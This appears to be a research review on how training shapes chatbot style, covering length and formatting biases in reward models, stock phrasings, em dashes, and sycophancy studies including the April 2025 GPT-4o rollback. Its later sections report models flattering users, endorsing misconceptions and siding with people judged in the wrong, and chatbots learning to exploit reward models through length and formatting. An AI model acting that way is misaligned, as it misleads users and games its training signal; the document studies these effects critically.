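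The base models' excess may be largely due to decoding, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text. Juzek and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. If a model assigns *suggest* a 40% probability and spreads the rest over *show*, *indicate* and a dozen other verbs, random sampling will produce *suggest* about 40% of the time, but greedy decoding will produce it every time. Greedy decoding should distort a base model's word frequencies more, because an aligned model's probabilities are usually already more concentrated. Repeating the comparison with random sampling would test this explanation.

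Sampling can also affect word choice. Most chatbots apply a filter such as top-p, which keeps only the most probable tokens, and *Lost in Sampling* introduces a measure of how much fitting human vocabulary such filters remove. Sampling is less likely to explain the grammatical findings. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* cites earlier experiments in which sampling settings affected lexical variety but had no systematic effect on Biber's dimensions, the broad scales that linguists build from his features.

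Cleaning the text probably helped the aligned models as well. Juzek and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini delete phrases like "Certainly, here is" before counting, while Reinhart and colleagues left them in.

Genre may matter most. Scientific abstracts are formal and full of information, so a model that writes everything a little like an abstract will do well on abstracts and badly on film scripts. The finding that aligned models are closer to people comes only from biomedical abstracts, so it should not be extended to conversation or fiction.

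### Different registers and different prompts

A matched continuation is a lenient test because it gives the model hundreds of words in the right style to copy. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* instead gave seven aligned models only a description of the situation, such as the speakers and topic of a conversation or the summary of a news story, and asked them to write the text. The tests covered conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, short stories and news.

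In all five registers, every model's texts differed from human texts much more than two random samples of human texts differed from each other, measured over all 67 Biber features at once. Conversation was especially hard for models to match. The ranking of models changed with the register and did not follow model size. Qwen models came closest to people in conversation, stories and news, and Apertus 70B came closest in academic and how-to writing. Including up to three human examples in the prompt usually helped only a little.

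Every model again used participial clauses and nominalizations more often than people did in every register, except for the Qwen models in stories. All the models used longer words than people did, and nearly all used more adjectives before nouns and less past tense. The models were not continuing human text in this study, so these results are not an artifact of the continuation test. However, the study included no base models, so it provides no further evidence about which part of training is responsible.

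Biber counts ordinary nouns separately from nominalizations, and aligned models used more of these ordinary nouns than people did in conversation, stories and how-to articles. The models seem to write too densely for conversation. In academic writing, however, they used fewer ordinary nouns than people did. Similarly, Ming and colleagues found that nouns made up a smaller share of the aligned Llama model's abstracts than of the base model's.

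Prompts can change the size of these effects. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, asked GPT-3.5 for college essays and Wikipedia entries, then compared how often common function words such as *the*, *not* and *that* appeared in each. The essays and entries were indistinguishable on the main dimension of variation with one prompt but clearly different with another, although they still differed less than human essays and entries did.

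*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* tested 16 models on British texts with several prompts and temperatures. (Temperature controls randomness. At 0 the model always picks the most likely next token, and at 1 it samples from its own probabilities.) Most models moved towards the "informational" end of Biber's first dimension, away from the "involved" style of conversation. This shift is a strong default but can be avoided, since some combinations of model and settings reproduced the original style very closely.

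The human texts in that study also became more informational between their first and second parts, by 1.5 points on average. Comparing a model's continuation with the opening it was given, instead of with the human continuation, would therefore attribute to the model a change that also occurs in human writing.

### Less variety in newer news writing

In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) measured how wide a repertoire models have, which rates of single features don't show, using the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles. They compared base models from before October 2023 (LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral) with aligned models released in 2024 (Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3, a newer Mistral and GPT-4o), and compared both groups with human paragraphs from 2023 and 2025. A hand-built computer grammar of English parsed every sentence and labeled its constructions.

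One measure of syntactic variety is the Shannon index, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of each construction. The index is 0.69 for a writer who uses two constructions equally often and 0.33 for one who uses them in a 90 to 10 split. People had the most varied syntax in both years, and their variety hardly changed. The 2024 models had less varied syntax than the older base models.

The drop in variety was larger for "lexical types", which are grammatical classes of words, such as verbs that take a noun phrase as their object. The base models had been more varied than people on this measure. The drop does not show that the newer models had a smaller vocabulary. The newer models used more adjectives, transitive verbs and common nouns, and fewer personal pronouns, names, dates and measurements. GPT-4o also produced very few quotations and rarely used *said*.

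Only 1% to 4% of the newer models' sentences had 15 tokens or fewer, compared with about a third of human sentences and 35% to 39% of the base models' sentences. The grammar nevertheless processed the newer models' sentences faster. GPT-4o's sentences of 41 to 45 tokens took an average of 36 seconds each, compared with 52 seconds for recent human sentences of the same length.

The title's suggestion that alignment caused all these differences goes beyond the evidence. The base and aligned models differ in age, developer, size and training data as well as post-training. Their prompts also differed. Base models continued a headline and three opening words, while aligned models were also told to write as a professional journalist and produce one paragraph of, for example, two or three sentences. The length instruction alone could lead a model to pack the news into a few long sentences. Gude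 and colleagues suspect that names and quotations are missing because post-training discourages models from inventing facts. A model given only a headline has few real names to use, so avoiding invention may make its style blander.

### Models released in 2025 and 2026

Most of the exact figures above come from models released in 2024. The evidence for persistence is strongest for participial clauses and nominalizations, because *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* found that Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Apertus, all from 2025, overuse both. The figures for *tapestry* and *camaraderie* describe GPT-4o and shouldn't be applied to its successors without a new count.

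Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026, *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*) studied chats, coding sessions and essays by nine leading 2026 models: four Claude models (including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5), three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. They looked for constructions that psychologists have found are hard for people to read, such as nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), stacks of nouns ("horror movie soundtrack generator") and inanimate subjects paired with verbs that normally need a living subject, as when an asymmetry "bites".

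All nine systems used more of these lifeless subjects, and more rare word sequences, than people did. In conversation, most also used longer grammatical dependencies, more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without *that*. The human comparison for conversation is weak because it uses film and television subtitles. But Clark and colleagues also translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back, which keeps roughly the same content in more ordinary wording, and most of the unusual features became rarer. Machine translation tends to make any text more ordinary, but sentences from Llama and the Olmo 3 base model, which serve as a control, changed much less when translated the same way.

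This does not necessarily contradict Gude and colleagues' finding that newer text is easy to parse, because the two studies measured different things in different genres and model generations. A computer grammar can process a stack of four nouns without trouble, even though a reader has to stop and work out what modifies what.

Raters may also have less influence on the most recent style. Within the Olmo 3 family, the effects grew from the base model to Instruct to Think, the version trained for reasoning. Clark and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning on math and code rewards saying more in fewer tokens, whether or not a person can follow the result. To test this, they fine-tuned a model with a penalty on length. The model learned to choose the shorter of two equivalent phrasings, even for constructions that were not in that training. The experiment shows that such pressure can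 produce dense language, but not that it did so in Claude or GPT. The effects also don't always grow in newer models, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons.

### Which stage changes the words

Most of these studies compare a base model with a finished one. *The One-Word Census* (2026) instead tested versions of several open models saved after each training stage, asking them for one-word answers. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the distance from the answers that other models tend to give fell from 5.88 bits in the base model to 2.44 after supervised fine-tuning, then only to 2.18 after DPO and 2.15 after reinforcement learning. The largest drop also came at fine-tuning in every other model family with intermediate versions.

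In about 200 requests to pick a word, the Olmo base model never answered *serendipity*. After supervised fine-tuning, it gave that answer 14% of the time, more often than any other word. Preference training then cut this to 7%, and reinforcement learning to 2%. Only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples contain the word, so repetition in the data doesn't obviously explain the result. The two smaller models given the same request never produced it.

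This is the best evidence so far against assuming that raters prefer every word a chatbot favors. But it concerns picking a word on request, which differs from choosing one in the middle of a paragraph. A matching experiment on prose would have to count how often *furthermore*, *crucial* and participial clauses appear after each training stage.

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) argues that alignment does not create the style at all. Four pairs of base and aligned models showed no significant difference on 24 features, from headings to "delve into". But with only 24 very uneven rates to compare, the test could hardly have detected even a large effect. In the OLMo 1B pair, the average rate rose from 8 to 105 times the human baseline, and the test still gave p = 0.26, because headings alone, at about 2,100 times the baseline, supplied most of that average. The highest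 rate of "delve into" came from a base model, Llama 3.1 8B. Either a few repetitive outputs inflated the count or the model's pretraining data already contained chatbot text.

Open models may also lack a habit that commercial models have. *Not X, but When* (2026) measured how often 12 versions of open models, including some saved after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, used the Mandarin equivalent of "not X but Y". The highest rate was 1.41 times per 10,000 characters, and most versions used it less than half as often as people, who used it 0.94 times. The commercial models used it 2.38 to 8.68 times. When open models lack a habit, comparing their training stages can't show where the commercial models got it.

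## Length, layout and stock sentence patterns

Longer answers tend to win comparisons. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang and colleagues report that winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160 in about 50,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, in which users vote between two chatbots' answers. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was the judge, the averages were 325 and 239.

Some of this advantage is deserved, because a longer answer can include more of what the rater wanted to know. But people don't seem to like length for its own sake. In an experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, they usually preferred the shorter version.

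### How a reward model learns to count words

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of RLHF's apparent success came from longer answers. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets and sorted answers from before and after RLHF by length, into bins 20 tokens wide. Scores should rise within each bin if RLHF improves the writing, but if it only makes answers longer, scores within each bin should stay the same while answers move into longer, higher-scoring bins.

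| Dataset | Source of preferences | Average tokens before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain within bins | Pairs in which the longer answer won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | human raters | 100 → 230 | 2% | 55.7% |
| RLCD | automatically generated pairs | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63.1% |
| Stack | upvotes on technical answers | 203 → 257 | 53% | 59.6% |

The 2% is probably too low, because WebGPT answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length, which left few of similar length to compare. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%. The Stack figure may be high because those answers were already near the length limit and had little room to grow.

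Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. The resulting models beat the supervised fine-tuned model in 56% to 64% of comparisons, almost the same as models trained with normal RLHF (58% to 63%). The judges were language models, which also tend to favour long answers, but that tendency can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the length-trained model averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while picking the longest of eight ordinary answers gave an average of 141 tokens and won 48%. Training a model towards longer answers, while the KL penalty kept it from rambling, apparently also made the answers more descriptive.

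Reward models take this shortcut because length is much easier to learn than accuracy or clarity, even though picking the longer answer is right only slightly more often than a coin flip (last column of the table). Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models' confidence on each training pair and found that it stayed near zero for most of them. In most of the pairs with confident predictions, the longer answer was the one labeled better, and when a confident prediction was wrong, it usually favored the longer answer.

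Balancing the data so that long and short answers won equally often had mixed results. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, so it had learned little besides length. On RLCD, its scores still tracked length closely. On Stack, though, the chatbot trained with the balanced reward model wrote shorter answers than it had before RLHF (148 tokens), and the judges preferred them to the normal RLHF answers 57% of the time. Length bias in RLHF is therefore avoidable, at least where the data contain something else to learn.

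### Correcting a score for length

By 2024, some developers of open models were posting implausibly high benchmark scores with very chatty models, and AlpacaEval and WildBench had both added a length correction, according to Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2*. An invented example shows how such a correction can work. Chatbots A and B answer 200 prompts, and a judge picks a winner each time:

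| Length of A's answer | Comparisons | Wins for A |
|---|---|---|
| same as B's | 100 | 45 |
| twice B's | 100 | 62 |

A wins 107 of the 200 comparisons, or 53.5%, so it ranks first. A logistic regression separates the chatbots' strengths, s, from the effect of length, γ:

log-odds that A wins = (s_A − s_B) + γ × log(length of A / length of B)

When the lengths are equal, the last term is zero, so s_A − s_B = log(45/55) = −0.20. When A's answer is twice as long, the log-odds are log(62/38) = 0.49. The difference of 0.69 equals γ × log 2, so γ is about 1, and doubling an answer's length roughly doubles its odds of winning. With the length term set to zero, the adjusted ranking puts B first, since A would win only 45% of comparisons at equal length. Adding terms for the number of headings, lists or bold phrases adjusts the ranking for style more generally.

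The regression can't distinguish padding from useful detail. Starling Beta, an open model from the same period, rose ten places in Chatbot Arena after preference training that also lengthened its answers. Interconnects describes the extra length as helpful to users, but a length adjustment would remove part of that gain. Adjusting the scores also doesn't change the chatbot itself, though it removes a reason to train for length.

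Penalizing length during training is more direct but harder to get right. In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, a simple length penalty stopped the reward from improving on two of the three datasets.

### Lists, bold type and emojis

Zhang and colleagues found similar biases in layout. They took answers with a given feature, made copies without it, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to choose between the two. Counting a tie as half a win, it chose the version with bold type 89.5% of the time, the version with emojis 86.75% and the version with a list 75.75%. In the larger preference datasets, people also tended to favour bold type and lists, though less strongly than GPT-4 did, but they did not favour emojis.

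To find out how much biased data it takes to create such a preference, the team removed every answer with bold type or lists from a set of preference pairs, leaving about 71,600 pairs. A reward model trained on these chose lists 51% of the time and bold type 57.5% of the time. The team then added pairs in which only the chosen answer had bold type or lists. When these made up 0.7% of the data, roughly 500 pairs, the reward model chose bold type 88% of the time and lists 77.5% of the time. With only 0.14%, or about 100 pairs, it chose lists 71.5% of the time. The experiment did not cover emojis, so the evidence on them comes only from the judges' choices.

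The bias carried over to chatbots. Llama 3 8B Instruct already used bold type and lists heavily, and DPO made it use them more, even when the reward model was trained on the cleaned data. Online training, in which the chatbot keeps writing new answers for the reward model to score, increased both further. This makes sense because adding a list is much easier than improving an argument, and online training repeatedly rewards the chatbot for adding one.

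Deleting every pair with these features removed 57% of the data and made the reward model worse. Splitting the reward into one score for quality and another that absorbs the effect of formatting worked better. This cut the preference for bold type from 89% to 54.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 54%, with almost no loss on RewardBench. In a ranking of eight chatbots by a corrected reward model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved up two places to first, and most of the Llama models dropped. The reward model was itself built on Llama and may still have favored Llama models.

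Training can change a chatbot's layout even when the reward isn't based on human preferences. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model trained in moral argument on its own rewards switched from headings and numbered lists to bullets and bold type. Among the style features measured, those the reward favored tended to increase (a correlation of 0.61).

Heavy formatting is still common, but fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can remove most of it. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, gave 637 Korean prompts to Qwen3.8-27B and found bullets in 97% of the answers and headings in 85%. Supervised fine-tuning on 519 short, plain examples cut these to 0.6% and zero, and shortened the typical answer from about 740 tokens to 77. An earlier attempt with 2,992 examples had barely changed the model, because the examples were too similar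 to its own writing.

The short answers also left things out. Warnings that investors should see, such as the possible loss of principal, became about 22 percentage points less common, and Han got most of the same drop by limiting the original model's length. (The records do not confirm which version of the model wrote the answers in that part of the study.)

### The em dash

In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models for essays on ten everyday topics. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, DeepSeek V3 used 7.0, and Meta's Llama models used none. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2 but ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so a rate as high as GPT-4.1's is unusual for a person but does occur.

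Freeburg traces chatbots' em dash habit to Markdown, the plain-text formatting system used on GitHub and many other sites, where various kinds of dash mark list items and section breaks. On this theory, models learn during pretraining that a dash separates units of thought, and raters who like well-organized text then reinforce the habit. When a user asks for plain prose, the model drops headings and bullets but keeps using em dashes because they are also ordinary punctuation.

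The experiment is consistent with the theory but is a weak test of it. Asking for prose without Markdown removed nearly all the formatting and left many of the em dashes. The instruction listed headers, bullets, bold text and lists and did not mention dashes, so an em dash habit with any other origin would have survived too. Some models kept using em dashes even when Freeburg banned them outright, which shows that the habit is hard to suppress but doesn't identify its origin.

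In Freeburg's only comparison of a base model with its aligned version, however, post-training removed em dashes. Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 per 1,000 words before post-training and none after. Freeburg also cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company had adjusted the frequency of em dashes in ChatGPT because of user preferences. The study has no direct evidence that preference training adds them. The large differences between developers suggest that something in how each company trains its models matters, but that could be the example answers or the pretraining data.

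Stock patterns may develop without raters. In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026), em dashes became 28.6% more common as a model trained repeatedly on its own text, while parenthetical remarks fell by more than half.

### "Not X but Y"

Another familiar chatbot habit is to reject one description and replace it with a grander one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) uses the classical name for this kind of self-correction and counts several versions of it, including "not only X but Y". In speeches, three Claude models used it 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 for human speakers. In informal answers to questions, the models used it 1.3 times per 10,000 words and people 8.2. Differences in the other genres were not statistically significant, and these two would not be either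 after correction for the seven tests run. The human speeches were also mostly by long-dead politicians such as Lincoln and Jefferson. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that chatbots overuse the pattern everywhere.

Boggia blames promotional web text and raters who reward confident phrasing, but says this is an inference. The study includes no base model or preference data.

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) tested the cause more directly in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. They counted related phrases in research papers on language processing, then had models write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. The model rows below are for 2026 titles.

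| Text | "rather than" per 1,000 words | "X, not Y" per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers, 2019 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Published papers, 2026 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.24 | 1.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.03 | 0.24 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final version | 0.21 | 0.00 |

The strict form of "not X but Y" rose only from 0.10 to 0.13 in the published papers, and "instead of" became rarer. Only particular ways of drawing a contrast have become fashionable, and the trend seems to have reached OpenAI's models after GPT-4o.

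Raters seem to like some of these phrases. Zamaraeva and colleagues tested whether a phrase raised an answer's chance of winning, using a regression like the one above to hold length constant. In two datasets with human raters, "rather than" multiplied the odds by 1.37 and 1.24, so the answer containing it would win about 58% and 55% of otherwise even comparisons. The effect was smaller with GPT-4o as the judge (1.09) and absent with GPT-4. Answers that contain "rather than" may also be better in other ways, such as drawing more careful distinctions.

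To isolate the phrase's effect, the team deleted the "rather than" clause from 424 sentences. All four reward models scored the full sentences higher on average. Replacing the clause with another of the same length made up more than half of the difference in score, so much of the apparent preference for contrast is again length bias. The original clause's remaining advantage could come from the contrast or from what the clause says, since each sentence had only one replacement.

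Instructions to be honest may also contribute. The UltraFeedback dataset contains answers that models wrote under randomly assigned principles. An instruction to be honest raised the odds of "not X but Y" by 34% and of "rather than" by 15%, compared with an instruction to be helpful. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that mentioning a stronger claim and then declining to make it is an easy way to look careful. But these were 2023 models following an instruction, and nobody has shown that training for honesty has the same effect.

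In the most direct test, preference training did not appear to make Tülu 3 8B use "rather than" more often, even though the judge behind its preference data slightly favored the phrase. The model used it 0.44 times per 1,000 words after supervised fine-tuning, 0.22 after DPO and 0.21 at the end of training. The drop may be chance, because the model's papers were short and the phrase was rare. Heavy use appears in commercial models whose training data are secret, as does the Mandarin version of the habit, which *Not X, but When* tentatively links to biased evaluators. A small preference among raters is now fairly well documented, but no experiment has shown that it leads to heavy use.

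Banning one phrase may not help much. When GPT-6 Sol revised its own papers, "rather than" fell from 2.24 to 1.89 uses per 1,000 words, but "X, not Y" rose from 1.42 to 1.94. The model seldom replaced one directly with the other in the same sentence.

### When training rewards brevity

Human feedback tends to make answers longer, so it is an unlikely source of the clipped, hard-to-read grammar that Clark and colleagues found in recent models. They suspect it comes from training on checkable answers. Researchers have a reason to penalize length in such training, because long chains of reasoning take a lot of computation. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a blanket penalty shortened the reasoning but hurt accuracy, while a penalty aimed at unimportant steps shortened it with better accuracy.

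For their own length-penalty experiment, Clark and colleagues had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, turn structured descriptions of events into single sentences. A correct sentence earned 1 point, minus a penalty λ for every token. Many of the sentences had two correct forms, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". For two forms that differ by Δ tokens, the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective gives

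log-odds of the short form = log-odds before training + λΔ / β

If the model starts out using both forms equally and β is 0.04, a penalty of 0.01 for one extra token raises the short form's share to 56% at the optimum. A penalty of 0.1 raises it to 92%.

In the experiment, the short forms became more common as the length penalty grew. Without a KL penalty, even the smallest length penalty made the model drop the optional "that" more than 98% of the time. People vary more, and tend to keep "that" when the words after it are hard to predict. The model was never told to be brief. It also began dropping "that" in phrases it had not been trained on, such as "sure that the door was locked".

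The effect did not extend far beyond "that". Of four less similar constructions, only the possessive changed, with "the old house's roof" replacing "the roof of the old house", and only without a KL penalty. The experiment did not test whether a length penalty produces stacked nouns or nouns used as verbs.

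## Praise, warmth and agreement

Chatbots can be pleasant in three ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose a student asks for comments on an essay that dates the signing of the Treaty of Versailles to 1920 instead of 1919. The chatbot might call the treaty "a pivotal moment", which is a positive tone about the subject. It might tell the student they have a gift for history, which is praise. Or it might not correct the date, which is deferring to the student on a fact. *Sycophancy* usually means the last two, although some authors use it for all three.

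A model can be prone to one kind of sycophancy and not another. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites two tests that ranked the same models in opposite orders. Gemini was the most sycophantic on SycEval, which mainly measures agreement with users' factual claims, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures affirmation of the user as a person.

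### Positive tone in academic prose

Mansfield, Laudenbach and Brown (2026), in *Beyond the "Feeling" of AI*, measured tone on its own. They had 12 models write matched continuations of 8,290 human texts and ran a classifier over every sentence. The classifier, GoEmotions, learned from 58,000 hand-labeled Reddit comments and scores each sentence on 28 categories. These are some of the results for academic writing (a sentence can count in more than one category):

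| Writer | Approval | Admiration | Disapproval | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 16.3% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 84.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 21.5% | 3.5% | 0.8% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 20.1% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 73.0% |

GPT-4o expressed approval almost four times as often as people did. GPT-5 Mini was much less expressive, showing slightly less admiration than people but still about twice as much approval. Some users complained that the newer ChatGPT wasn't friendly enough.

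The presentation calls this sycophancy, which goes too far. When GPT-4o writes that an approach "exemplifies a necessary shift", it is praising the approach, and the text has no user to flatter. Mansfield and colleagues also give no emotion scores for base models, so the figures don't show how much of the enthusiasm comes from post-training. The classifier counts a researcher's cautious remark that something *may* have a positive impact as approval, just like GPT-4o's sweeping endorsements, so the difference in tone may be even larger than the percentages suggest.

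### How preference data rewards agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), is the standard early study of agreement. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset for 23 features, then used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected which answer people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. The effects were small, with no feature changing the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful answers.

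The team then set agreement against truth directly. They collected 266 misconceptions and asked the reward model behind Claude 2 to choose between an answer that endorsed the misconception and one that corrected it. The endorsement beat a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually lost to a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still won 45% of the time. (This was a demanding test, because each endorsement was the best-scoring of 4,096 attempts.)

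Reinforcement learning had mixed effects on Claude 2's sycophancy. Some kinds increased, but the model was already sycophantic when this stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

Chatbots can agree with users often without being wrong as often. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 test on medical and mathematical questions in which models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases but switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues therefore judged whether each user's claim was valid before deciding whether agreeing with it was a fault.

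Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta graded answers in three human preference datasets for agreeableness. In HH-RLHF, annotators preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. The team calls this preference weak and notes that it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, as with correct factual claims.

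That describes the raters fairly, but it may understate how agreeable the chatbots become. Most of the weakness comes from ties, and without them the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets. If agreeableness were the only difference between two answers, the amplification formula would turn 59% into about 97% at β = 0.1. A reward model may also learn to reward agreement in general from cases where the user happened to be right.

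The bias toward agreement also depends on who the raters are. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, voters in Chatbot Arena, who judge answers to their own questions, favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Raters in Community Alignment slightly favored the less agreeable one. Developers could reduce the bias by collecting preferences differently, although the Meta team did not train a model to check.

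### Taking the user's side

Requests for personal advice often have no correct answer, so Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, used people's judgments as the standard. They found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. In an example reproduced by The Decoder, someone had hung their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans, and GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable".

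These rates cover only answers that clearly took a side. A typical model did so in 885 of its 3,027 answers to general advice questions.

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed them or didn't. Those who talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments with written scenarios. All of these results are based on what people said right after one conversation, not on what they did later.

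People liked the affirming chatbot better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the same research, reports a difference of about 9% in rated quality. A developer who trains a chatbot on such ratings will reward affirmation along with whatever else raises them.

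One experiment gave people the same verdict in either warm, humanlike wording or neutral, machinelike wording. The wording made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. The harm came from being told they were right, so a more neutral tone would not have protected them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

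OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including adjustments to memory, more recent data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked good individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

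OpenAI's checks before launch mostly missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, which is consistent with later experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. Two days after the release, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

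This is the best-documented case in which user ratings appear to have made a commercial chatbot more flattering. It does not clearly establish the effect of thumbs-up data, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment.

### Written rules on tone

Developers also choose a tone deliberately and write it down. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). OpenAI's summary of an earlier version describes the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and says that it can be adapted. When OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o, the February 2025 version already included a rule that the assistant should push back politely instead of saying yes to everything.

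Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company published in January 2026, also calls for a kind manner without false agreement, and explains more of the reasoning. Claude should care about the people it talks to but not flatter them, and should avoid even the white lies that many people consider polite.

These documents influence a model only through training. OpenAI says that when it designs reward signals, it considers whether answers fit the Model Spec, whether they are correct and whether users like them. Anthropic has Claude use the constitution to help write example conversations and rank possible answers. Both companies have to turn broad ideals into instructions for scoring particular answers, which can change what the ideals mean.

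Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this step. They asked Claude Opus to write scoring rubrics for 20 appealing values, such as empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Under the rubric for social harmony, the judge had to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained a small Llama model with each rubric, and again with a rubric that favored the opposite value. The models trained for the appealing values wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained for the opposite values and 37.9% with a neutral judge.

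The effect is small, and the team chose these values because they seemed likely to cause problems. Values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. Even so, the gap grew throughout training, although nobody had asked for agreement.

### Does warmth cost accuracy?

The strongest evidence that training chatbots to be warm makes them less accurate comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to sound warmer while keeping the content the same, then fine-tuned five models on the rewrites. Error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, though the abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and 12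 points higher when users also expressed an emotion.

Fine-tuning itself doesn't seem to have caused the extra errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models'. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and math, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem. The warmth training used only example answers, so a model can pick up this trade-off between warmth and accuracy without preference training.

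It is less clear that a friendly tone alone causes the errors. The warmth training included validating language as well as empathy and informality, so the models were partly learning to agree. But errors also rose on plain questions where the user expressed no opinion, which agreement can't explain.

Warmth may help because people who feel judged may stop asking questions, or may reject a correction they would accept from someone kinder. Acknowledging a real grievance or a correct claim is also accurate, not sycophantic. The popularity of warm chatbots is weaker support for warmth, because people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues also preferred the answers that made them less willing to apologize.

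Post-training does not inevitably produce false agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 aligned models, the rate of false agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. They did not measure how warm the models sounded, so the low rates don't prove that a chatbot can be both warm and firm. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but have not tried it. Until someone does, it makes sense for developers to keep the warm manner and test separately for false agreement.

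### Feedback on a student's draft

Sharma and colleagues tested how five AI assistants, all from 2023 or earlier, gave feedback on math solutions, arguments and poems. The assistants commented more favorably on the same text when users said they liked it or had written it, and less favorably when users said they disliked it. In Claude 2, this bias grew during reinforcement learning.

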